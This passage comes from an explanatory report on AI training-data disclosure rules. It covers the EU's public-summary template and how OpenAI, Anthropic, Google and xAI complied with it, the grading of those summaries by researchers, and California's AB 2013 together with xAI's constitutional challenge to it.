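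The middle of the form deals with sources, and the required detail varies a good deal between them.

| Source | What the developer must disclose | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest | The datasets are already public |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of data | The rightsholders are parties to the agreements |
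| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Commercially sensitive details about sources should stay confidential |
| Websites the developer crawled | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour, collection period, kinds of content, and a list of the largest domains | Readers need meaningful information, but in summarised form |
| User data | Whether it used people's chats or data from its other services, and which services | Minimal information is enough |
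| Synthetic data (made by AI models) | Names of the models if they are on the market, a description if not | Developers should not be able to use synthetic data to avoid the other fields |

The last category covers anything else, such as scanned books or answers written by hired experts. The form ends with a section on data processing, where the developer describes how it respected copyright opt-outs, since EU law allows text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. The developer also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content.

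A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one kind, such as text, that the developer used. At most 33 datasets of each kind can therefore count as large. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave unnamed a dataset of 300 billion tokens, about the length of two million novels.

The template requires the developer to list some of its sources of training data, but not the proportions in which it mixed them.

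### How well the trade-secret reasoning holds up

The reasoning is most convincing for public datasets. A company that names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, tells its competitors about a source they can already download. It keeps private the more valuable knowledge of how it filtered the pages and how heavily it used them.

A yes-or-no answer about licensed data keeps the price and terms of each deal confidential, which seems reasonable. But it also hides the sellers' names, which in many cases would reveal much less than the price and terms. Without those names, the journalists who wrote a publisher's articles may not know that it sold its archive, and a rival publisher trying to value its own archive won't know either.

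The reasoning is weakest for other private datasets. Suppose a data broker copies a photographer's pictures without asking and sells them to an AI developer. The photographer is not a party to the sale, so she has no way of learning about it except through the developer's summary. Yet the developer has to name the dataset only if its identity is already public. Otherwise it gives a general description, which can indicate that the data includes copyrighted work. Recital 107 gives "large private or public databases" as examples of what to list, so the template requires less here than the recital suggests.

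Without the rule on synthetic data, a company could train one model on pirated books, train a second model on the first one's output, and truthfully report that the second was trained on synthetic text.

### The rule for listing web domains

The developer must rank the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each, and list the top 10%. A domain means a whole site, such as example.com, not a single page. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The developer can supply the list as a downloadable file. The instructions don't require it to state how much content it took from each domain.

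The ranking has to be representative across text, images, audio and video, but the Commission did not explain how. An earlier draft would have required the top 10% for each kind of data separately, according to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether the final rule applies to each kind separately or to all the data combined, and how to measure size. He warned that the vagueness could encourage companies to disclose less.

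How a developer measures content can determine which sites appear in the summary. The text of 400,000 newspaper articles takes up roughly 2 gigabytes, about as much as an hour of high-definition video. If the developer measured sites by total bytes, a site with a few hours of video would rank above a national newspaper.

The rule also covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. Pages that the developer got through Common Crawl count as part of a public dataset, so the developer doesn't have to list their domains. A site owner could search Common Crawl for their pages, but only if the developer says which of Common Crawl's many dated versions it used.

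### A crawl of one million domains

Suppose Larkspur crawls one million domains to train Heron 3. If it is too big to count as a medium-sized firm, it lists 100,000 of them. If it qualifies for the lighter rule, 5% would be 50,000, so the limit of 1,000 applies instead. (The 5% figure matters only to a firm that crawls fewer than 20,000 domains.)

The list can cover most of the content while leaving out nearly all the sites, because web content is very unevenly spread. In a rough model where a site's size is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth-largest site has a tenth as much content as the largest, the top 100,000 domains would hold about 84% of what Larkspur collected, and the top 1,000 about 52%. Either list would be fairly useful to a researcher who wants to know what mainly shaped the model.

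A large newspaper ranked 300th would be on both. It would learn that Larkspur trained on material from its site, and it could use the crawler's name and the collection period to check whether it was blocking that crawler at the time. It would not learn how many articles Larkspur took, which ones, or whether they came from behind its paywall. If the newspaper began blocking the crawler halfway through the collection period, the list wouldn't show whether Larkspur took its pages before or after the block began.

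A local-history site with 40 pages might rank 600,000th and would be on neither list. The owner would learn almost nothing from its absence, because 900,000 other crawled domains would be missing from even the longer list. The owner could search the site's server logs for the crawler's name. A match would prove that the crawler visited, but Larkspur might have filtered the pages out before training.

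The Commission recommends that developers answer requests from people in this position about particular domains. Answering is voluntary, so the owner depends on Larkspur's goodwill.

### What three developers published

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

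| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the summary | September 2, 2026, a day before the model reached the EU market | July 23, 2026, the same day | July 2, 2026, more than seven months after |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Private datasets not licensed by rightsholders | "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | "diverse domains and content types" | Educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics |
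| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | A link to a list of Google's crawlers |
| Collection period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only a knowledge cut-off, January 2025 |
| Largest domains | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services | Kinds of site, plus ".com, .org, and .net" | Sites in education, government, law and research |
| User data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions of users who agree or send feedback, and some employee use | Google products, including chats in Gemini apps |
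| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models | Types of model only | The Gemini 3 family, plus unnamed internal models |

The entries for the largest domains fail the test of whether a named reader can act on them, because a newspaper could not learn from "general-interest sites" or ".com" whether a company had crawled it. Google's entry is also not specific to one model, since the company's summary for Gemma 4 uses almost exactly the same wording. None of the three entries appears to meet the instruction to list domain names.

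The collection periods are more informative. A newspaper that has blocked ClaudeBot since February 2024 can tell that Anthropic's reported crawling began after the block, and would have a strong complaint if its articles appeared in the data. OpenAI's period is much harder to use because it starts in 2013, two years before the company was founded. That date might refer to when pages first appeared online, or to crawling by someone else.

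Some of the most useful details are in the less prominent fields. Anthropic disclosed that part of its data came from "acquired physical texts", so authors can see that its sources go beyond the web. OpenAI named three of the models that produced its synthetic data. On licensing, Anthropic answered only "yes", while OpenAI added a box marked "Other" instead of choosing "yes" or "no" and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives.

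OpenAI wrote that its disclosures also apply to all later releases "in the model lifecycle", which probably includes GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers may use one summary for several models if the content would be identical, but OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether the November model was trained on anything new.

### How researchers have graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks. An evaluator gives each answer no, half or full credit, and important questions count for more. This produces a transparency score, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, based on whether people can find and understand it.

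In January 2026 they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other developers. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%, though Microsoft may not have meant it as the official summary. Its answer to whether Microsoft had trained on public data was that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

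*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published in Tech Policy Press in March, argued that if small developers could produce these summaries, well-funded laboratories could too.

Many more summaries have appeared since. By early December, the same research group, AI Accountability Lab, had found 80 for its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It had graded 64 of them and judged that another 46 models should have a summary but don't. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C. Several small European developers received A or A+.

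AI Accountability Lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), explains the low grades. By then, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and most that cited Common Crawl didn't give the version. Some companies wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, so readers couldn't tell whether they had filtered it for the model in question. The reviewers also found several summaries only after a long search.

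These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, which doesn't always match how much a reader learns. Bria, an image-model company that trains only on licensed data, scored 87% and 95% partly because the form requires so little about licensed data. Google got a better usefulness grade than Anthropic, although Anthropic named a dataset and gave a collection period and Google did neither. The scores for individual sections are more useful to a copyright holder. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave Anthropic's section on crawled data only 24% for usefulness, compared with 49% for the whole summary.

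Blankvoort and colleagues also count optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward companies that volunteer more. A low grade therefore does not mean that a company broke the law. In the published study, one person scored each document and a second checked the scores, so there were no independent scores to compare.

### Deadlines and enforcement

A developer must publish the summary by the day its model reaches the EU market. If it trains the model further on data that changes the answers in the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

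| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Models that reach the market from this date need a summary |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the rule |
| August 2, 2027 | Models released before August 2025 need a summary too |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027, but not its requirement to summarise training content. For older models, a developer that can't recover some of the information may leave gaps if it identifies and justifies them. Open Future, a group that campaigns for openness, warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that companies might present new models as updates to old ones to use the later deadline for older models.

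The year without enforcement seems to have affected when providers published their summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated July 30, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

The office can now demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity (*L'UE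 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

A request for information is not a finding against a company, and there appear to have been no fines over training-data summaries by early December. The office could sensibly start with the domain field, because it could confirm that a summary lists no domain names without seeing any of the company's data. Judging whether a description is "comprehensive" would take much longer.

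### The complaint that individual works stay invisible

Copyright holders object that even a perfectly completed form doesn't identify individual works. A novelist might learn that a company used books, or that it crawled a site known for hosting pirated copies, but not whether it used her novel.

The Commission responds that a list of works would go beyond the "summary" that the act requires. The AI Office won't check individual works. The Commission refers rightsholders to mediation and to the courts, which can order a company to disclose information under a separate EU directive on intellectual property. But a court may require some evidence before it makes that order, and the summary was supposed to help the novelist find it.

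A complete public list of web data would be unwieldy, since a crawl may contain billions of pages, but a developer could let people search for a domain, title or author without publishing the list. The owner of the local-history site could then check whether it was included, while a competitor could reconstruct the dataset only slowly, one query at a time. A list of the books a company bought and scanned should be even easier to produce, because the company probably has purchase records.

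In 2026, the European Parliament called for stronger transparency and fair payment for rightsholders, as the European Commission (2026) noted in its July reply.

Orr (2026) raises a different objection in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, which is that listing a dataset's contents does not reveal the practices and reasoning behind it. Even if a developer listed every domain, a reader would not know why it kept one medical site and discarded another. That decision might affect a hospital more than the names of the sites, but it is also much closer to a real trade secret.

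### The complaint that domain lists help rivals and litigants

A developer might object that a list of its largest domains shows competitors where it found good material, such as an archive of engineering manuals that took months to discover. The Commission took trade secrets into account when it limited the list to the top domains.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for unusual sources, but much less so for the list as a whole. Large developers crawl the same public web, so their lists would probably overlap heavily. The list also doesn't reveal how the developer filtered each site or how much weight it gave the filtered data. Developers could reduce the risk further by publishing the names alphabetically, since the template doesn't require ordering by size. If one archive were a valuable secret, a company could ask the AI Office for permission to leave out that archive instead of leaving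 out every name.

Litigation may be the greater worry, since a newspaper or any of the thousands of other sites on the list could use it to support a lawsuit. But the summary's stated purpose is to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so the risk of being sued is a poor reason to withhold the list. A developer with a good legal defence, such as proof that it respected every opt-out, can include that evidence in the same document.

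The first large company to name its domains could still attract lawsuits that its competitors avoid. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested in December 2025 that companies were each waiting for another to publish the first fully compliant summary. The AI Office could remove the disadvantage of going first by giving all of them the same deadline for publishing their lists.

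## California's training-data statements and xAI's lawsuit against them

California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers much of the same ground as the EU's template but gives developers no form to fill in. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Three days earlier xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had sued to stop the state from enforcing it, arguing that the act would force xAI to publish trade secrets. (The company now calls itself SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, but the case keeps the old name.)

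### The twelve items

A developer must post documentation on its website before it makes a generative AI system available to Californians, whether or not it charges for it. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind the system. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the summary has to cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
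3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers)
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
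10. when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data

Five of these items need only a yes or no, and three more need a number or a date. The detail required for the others depends on what "high-level" means. The Legislature did not define "high-level", "dataset" or "data point". Larkspur could truthfully count Heron 2's training text as 12 trillion tokens or as several billion web pages.

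The act covers much more than SB 53. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that it has no size threshold and no general exemption for models with public weights. It applies to systems released since January 2022, and to companies that materially change how someone else's model works by retraining it. Its narrow exemptions cover certain systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

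AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The Attorney General would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which he also used against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Unlike SB 53, the act does not let developers redact trade secrets, and this omission is central to xAI's case.

### Four statements compared

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs that cover all the company's systems at once. xAI (2025) put a disclosure of about a page at the end of its safety framework. Anthropic answered the items one by one in a longer document. In January, Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compared Anthropic's document with OpenAI's. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project later criticised Anthropic's in detail in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

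| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named sources | None. Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers | None. Web pages from its own crawler, data from commercial suppliers, and data from users who opted in | None. Public internet data, and data from third parties, users and contractors |
| Amount of data | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" | "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" |
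| Copyright status | Some data "may be protected by copyright", some is in the public domain | "may include" material under others' rights, some is in the public domain | Some is in the public domain, and xAI has "the necessary rights" to the rest |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes, including in reinforcement learning and fine-tuning |

None of the three names a dataset, a website or a publisher. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, is no more specific, listing "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" as its sources. Unusually, it discloses that the company's proprietary data includes "synthetic distilled data". Distillation means training a model on another model's output, so Inflection relied partly on another model, which the statement does not identify.

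Anthropic's figure for the amount of data, "billions", is the oddest. Johnston thinks it is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, and notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5 supports him, since the company ticked the range above 10 trillion tokens for text, more than ten times the largest number that would normally be described as billions. "Billions" may have been literally true, since 10 trillion is many billions, but it would mislead a reader who took it as an estimate.

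The act requires a developer to disclose whether its data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent. xAI avoided the question by giving a legal conclusion, that it has the rights it needs, "including because certain datasets were purchased or licensed". The word "including" leaves room for other grounds, such as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A photographer can't tell from this whether xAI licensed her pictures or believes it didn't need a license.

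OpenAI's dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021, although it had released GPT-3 in 2020. The 2021 date may apply only to systems that the act covers. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says collection began in about March 2013, and neither document explains the five-year gap.

### Sentences that would fit any model

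The table marks some of the wording in the four statements according to whether another developer could have used it unchanged.

| Developer | Wording or claim | Fits any model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It uses data so that its systems "better understand human language and the world" | Yes |
| OpenAI | It processes data "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models" | Yes |
| OpenAI | It began collecting data in about 2018 | No |
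| Anthropic | Aggregate consumer information may be there "to the extent such information is present" in its sources | Yes |
| xAI | Its datasets "may incidentally include personal information" | Yes |
| xAI | It used data from users for every Grok model except Grok 1 | No |
| xAI | It began training Grok 2 in about February 2024 | No |
| Inflection AI | Its data furthers a mission to unite emotional and "raw" intelligence | Not quite, but it describes the company and not the data |

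Most of the specific entries are dates, which matter almost only to people who blocked a crawler or changed a privacy setting on a particular day. The entry about Grok 1 is more widely useful, because users can learn from it that xAI has trained on their data since the second model.

Anthropic's sentence about consumer information is true of any dataset. As Johnston points out, the act requires the developer to find out whether its data contains such information. Anthropic also referred readers to its system cards for the period in which it collected public data, but Johnston found that the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest public model, didn't give the period.

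Johnston suspected that Claude had written Anthropic's statement. An AI-text detector classed all of it as machine-written, though the detector could be wrong, and the file's title still began with "[DRAFT]". Johnston also gave Claude only the text of the law and asked it to write a deliberately vague statement for an imaginary laboratory. Some of the phrases it produced were nearly identical to Anthropic's. There is nothing wrong with using Claude for paperwork, but if an AI model can produce much of a disclosure without knowing anything about the company's data, readers learn very little about the data from those passages. Johnston still considered Anthropic's statement perhaps the best of the large developers', and in many ways the most detailed.

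### What xAI disclosed in Europe

While its lawsuit was pending, xAI filled in the EU's much longer form. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the amounts of text, images, audio and video each in the form's highest range. It gives the dates of xAI's crawling as January 2024 to June 2026. The kinds of content it mentions include source code, social media posts, photographs and visual art. Like the other large developers, xAI listed no web domains.

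The section on licences reveals more than anything in the California statement. xAI ticked text and images as data it had licensed commercially from rightsholders, but not audio or video. A record label could conclude that xAI got its audio some other way. A later version, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, adds that xAI's third-party data includes "licensed visual content, creator-sourced content" and datasets made to order.

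OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed more in Europe than in California. Both named Common Crawl, and Anthropic disclosed its "acquired physical texts", which Johnston had looked for in its California statement and not found. These details can't be trade secrets now, because the companies have published them. xAI could fairly reply that the EU form allows for trade secrets and AB 2013 does not.

### xAI's objections to the act

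In its complaint, described in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI argues that a model gains an advantage by learning from sources competitors haven't found. xAI says that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset OpenAI lacked, OpenAI "would almost certainly acquire that dataset", and that xAI would do the same in reverse. It therefore regards the sources, sizes and types of its datasets, and how it uses them in development, as trade secrets, along with its methods of cleaning data.

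To show that it protects these secrets, xAI described confidentiality clauses in employment contracts, storage that only certain staff can access, and alerts when someone opens or moves certain datasets. It also cited court orders in lawsuits involving OpenAI and Perplexity that let only the lawyers in each case see the training data.

xAI based three constitutional claims on this. It argued that forced publication would take its property without compensation and would compel it to speak. It also argued that the act is too vague, because a developer can't tell whether "the Internet" adequately describes a source or whether it must name, for example, the Library of Congress.

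xAI also doubted that the information would help anyone except its competitors. A consumer choosing an app for driving directions, it argued, can't tell whether a model trained on 10,000 road maps is better than one trained on 1,000, and would do better to try the app. This is a good point about the number of data points. It is much weaker for personal information or copyright, which a person may care about however well the product works. It also overlooks the hospital with Portuguese notes, which would want to know how much Portuguese was in the data before paying for a trial.

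The day after suing, xAI posted its own statement, which it described as a high-level disclosure that revealed no trade secrets. So its case depends on the act requiring more than xAI has already published.

### When forced publication is a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If the government seizes property outright, it generally has to pay, however good its reasons. If it only regulates property, courts usually weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. xAI claimed a taking under both approaches. Its more ambitious argument was that publishing a secret destroys the owner's right to keep others out, which makes it equivalent to a seizure.

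The US Supreme Court dealt with trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides, and Congress later let the agency disclose some of it. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It then asked what Monsanto could have expected when it submitted each batch of data:

- Before late 1972, the law did not promise confidentiality, so disclosure was not a taking.
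- From then until 1978, the law did promise it for material marked as a trade secret, so disclosure could be a taking.
- After Congress changed the rules in 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to sell pesticides anyway, so disclosure was not a taking.

Timing could therefore matter a lot to xAI. It began gathering data in March and April 2023 and, by its own account, began training Grok 1 and Grok 1.5 in about August 2023. A legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September, about when xAI says it began training Grok 3 and Grok 4. The claim looks strongest for the earliest models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that applying the act to older models could help xAI's case. But California had never promised xAI confidentiality the way Congress promised it to Monsanto between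 1972 and 1978.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more helpful to xAI. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, ordered by quantity, and could publish the lists if doing so might benefit public health. A federal appeals court blocked the law as a taking. The lead opinion accepted that the companies had guarded their recipes carefully and that publication would destroy the recipes' value. It found that the state had not shown enough benefit from publishing each brand's list, and it rejected the argument that the companies had voluntarily given up their secrets by selling cigarettes in Massachusetts.

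The ruling comes from the First Circuit, so it doesn't bind courts in California. The Massachusetts law also required a complete list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, which is close to a recipe. AB 2013 calls for a summary, and none of its twelve items expressly requires the proportions of the data mixture. The two laws would be much more similar if California required the name and size of every dataset.

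### When the state can require a company to publish facts

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Courts review these laws under tests of varying strictness, and the outcome often depends on which test they apply.

| Test | What the state must show | Where it usually applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it | Laws that compel speech because of its content |
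| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, without going further than necessary | Limits on commercial speech, and some compelled commercial speech |
| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, with no undue burden | Compelled commercial statements that are factual and uncontroversial |

Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer whose advertisements said that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells.

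The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since extended the test beyond misleading advertisements. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it let the city require phone shops to give customers factual information about exposure to radio waves. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), it blocked a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because reputable scientific sources disagreed about the danger, and a state can't make companies take its side in such a dispute.

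Two recent rulings are closer to xAI's case. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated kinds of content that the state listed. The Ninth Circuit found that this would force the companies to reveal opinions on contentious subjects, which is not commercial speech. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), by contrast, the court treated reports that drug makers had to file with a state agency as commercial speech, even though companies don't file such reports to advertise.

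AB 2013 looks more like the drug reports. The number of tokens a company used and whether it bought them are matters of fact. The items on "intended purpose" are slightly closer to opinion, but a company that explains why it removed duplicate pages is hardly taking a political position.

### Why Judge Bernal refused the injunction

xAI asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused, because the company had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its claims. PPC Land (2026) gives a detailed account of the order.

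xAI did win a preliminary point. California had argued that the company had no right to sue, since the state had not acted against it. Bernal disagreed, because xAI had posted a limited statement and plainly did not want to add to it, and the state had refused to rule out enforcement.

The taking claim failed because xAI had described its secrets too generally. In the Ninth Circuit, a company claiming a trade secret must identify it precisely enough to distinguish it from what people in the field already know. xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It argued that the differences were valuable, but did not allege that it had a unique dataset, an unusual amount of data or a distinctive cleaning method. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), Bernal accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be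 trade secrets" but faulted xAI's "generalized, abstract" pleading.

Larkspur can illustrate the difference. Suppose it told a court:

> Our datasets are valuable because our competitors do not have them.

Any developer could write that, and a judge could not tell what the secret was. Larkspur would do much better with a statement like this, filed under seal so that only the court and the state's lawyers could read it:

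> In 2025 we paid three shipping companies for exclusive use of 30 years of engine repair logs. Without the logs, Heron 3's score on our repair test falls from 71% to 48%. Eleven employees know who the sellers are.

A judge could now compare the secret with what the act requires. The act's first item covers "sources or owners", so Larkspur might comply by publishing "engine repair records bought from transport companies" without naming the sellers. If the state insisted on the names, Larkspur would have a serious claim. Because courts can seal such details, a company can prove that it has a real secret without making it public.

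xAI came closer on speech. Bernal treated the statements as probably commercial, since they help people decide whether to use one model or another, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought that xAI's argument that no consumer could make use of the information "strained credulity". But he had too little evidence to decide whether the act goes further than it needs to, and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim in the end. An injunction requires more than a possibility.

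He was less receptive to the vagueness claim, because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and because a list of requirements can be open-ended and still give fair warning.

The order left the largest issues open. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses, Bernal did not hold that the act is constitutional. He also did not decide whether any particular xAI dataset is a trade secret or how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, so a developer can't read the ruling as approval of a one-page statement.

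### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case is No. 26-1591. It wants strict scrutiny, and argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. In its view, a notice about training data proposes nothing, and xAI has no commercial reason to publish one. It also distinguishes *Stolfi*, where drug makers reported to an agency and not directly to the public. In its reply, according to Popular AI, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

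Attorney General Bonta answered that the act covers facts that help consumers choose between models, and called this "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The state also maintains that xAI has not identified any secret the act would require it to publish.

Several outside groups supported the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups that compares the statements to ingredient labels. The brief notes that xAI's own lawyers likened training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at the February hearing. In response to the point about commercial motive, it says that food companies don't want to disclose saturated fat either. It goes further than Bernal did by urging the court to use the easier *Zauderer* test. The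 Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) likewise argues for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

The strongest point in the nonprofit's brief may be that xAI writes its own statement. xAI can add any explanation it likes, whereas in the glyphosate case the state supplied wording that the companies thought misleading.

But the freedom to choose the words also makes it unclear how much the act requires. The twelve items are only a minimum, because the act requires documentation "including, but not limited to" them. At oral argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Bonta could answer her question fairly easily by publishing guidance on how much is enough.

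California may have a reason not to define what AB 2013 requires. Sokhansanj observes that if the state accepted the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic as adequate, xAI could hardly claim that compliance would expose its secrets. But the state would also be conceding that the law requires very little. If it demanded more, copyright holders would benefit, and xAI's taking claim would become more plausible. Leaving the standard undefined avoids both outcomes for now, but readers have only the current statements to go on.

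The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his court until it does, and developers must still post their statements. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so a ruling for California would not finally settle whether the act is valid.

The reasoning could matter well beyond training data. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, expects that the case could set a precedent that invalidates or weakens transparency laws across the country. A broad ruling on speech would be the greater threat to SB 53. That act lets companies redact trade secrets, which protects it from much of the taking argument, but its summaries of catastrophic risk involve more judgement than a count of tokens does. A company could argue that they resemble the opinions in *X Corp.*

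### Rivals or copyright claims

Companies say they write vaguely to protect their methods from competitors. Critics suspect they are also protecting themselves from copyright claims by authors, artists and publishers. Each motive would lead companies to leave out somewhat different details, because some details would help competitors and others would mainly help copyright holders.

| Item | Use to a competitor | Use to a copyright holder | What the large developers wrote |
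|---|---|---|---|
| Names of unusual sources | High | High | Nothing |
| Cleaning methods | High | Low | A general sentence |
| Whether any data is under copyright | Almost none | Some | "May", or a claim to have the necessary rights |
| Whether they bought or licensed data | Low | Some | Partial answers |
| Total amount of data | Low | Low | A very wide range |

The silence on cleaning methods fits the companies' explanation well, because a good filter can take months of experiments to develop and knowing how it works would be of little use to a novelist. xAI's internal precautions and lawsuits also suggest that its concern is real. It sued a former engineer in 2025 for allegedly taking secrets about Grok, and it also sued OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses xAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the second suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly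 obtained or used its confidential information. The two cases show that xAI worries about rivals, but both were about employees who allegedly took secrets, which is quite different from a rival learning anything useful from a public summary.

Competition is a much weaker explanation for the answers on copyright. Every competitor already knows that a model trained on the public web has learned from copyrighted work, so a plain "yes" would reveal nothing new. Yet the companies wrote "may" or avoided the question. Their lawyers have reason to be cautious, because a company can't know what an admission will cost while the law is unsettled. Anthropic faces a $1.5 billion settlement over claims about its training data, and courts disagree about when training is fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* describes how 13 authors who lost to Meta on fair use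 sought permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings.

Johnston gives the example of pirated books. Litigation revealed that Anthropic had downloaded large collections of them, but in its California statement the company says only that the data "may include" material to which others hold rights. A reader of the statement would not know to ask whether Anthropic had trained on pirated books. The omission is a breach only if Anthropic trained a covered model on them, since the act concerns only data used in development.

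OpenAI's lobbying also suggests that developers resist disclosure for reasons other than protecting secrets from competitors. In December 2025 its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers that they should not make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in a training set (Wu (2025), *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). His stated reason was that companies and copyright holders increasingly work together. A private answer to one novelist about one book would be nearly useless to a competitor, though thousands of such answers might reveal more. Developers also had money at stake, since the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have let copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer failed to tell them about its use of their work.

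There is also evidence against the copyright explanation. Authors and publishers have sued without help from AB 2013, and a court can order the company they sue to show its data to their lawyers. A company can also admit that a dataset contains copyrighted work without admitting infringement. OpenAI came close to admitting that its data contains copyrighted work when it wrote that the data "may be protected by copyright", and this probably added little to the lawsuits it already faced.

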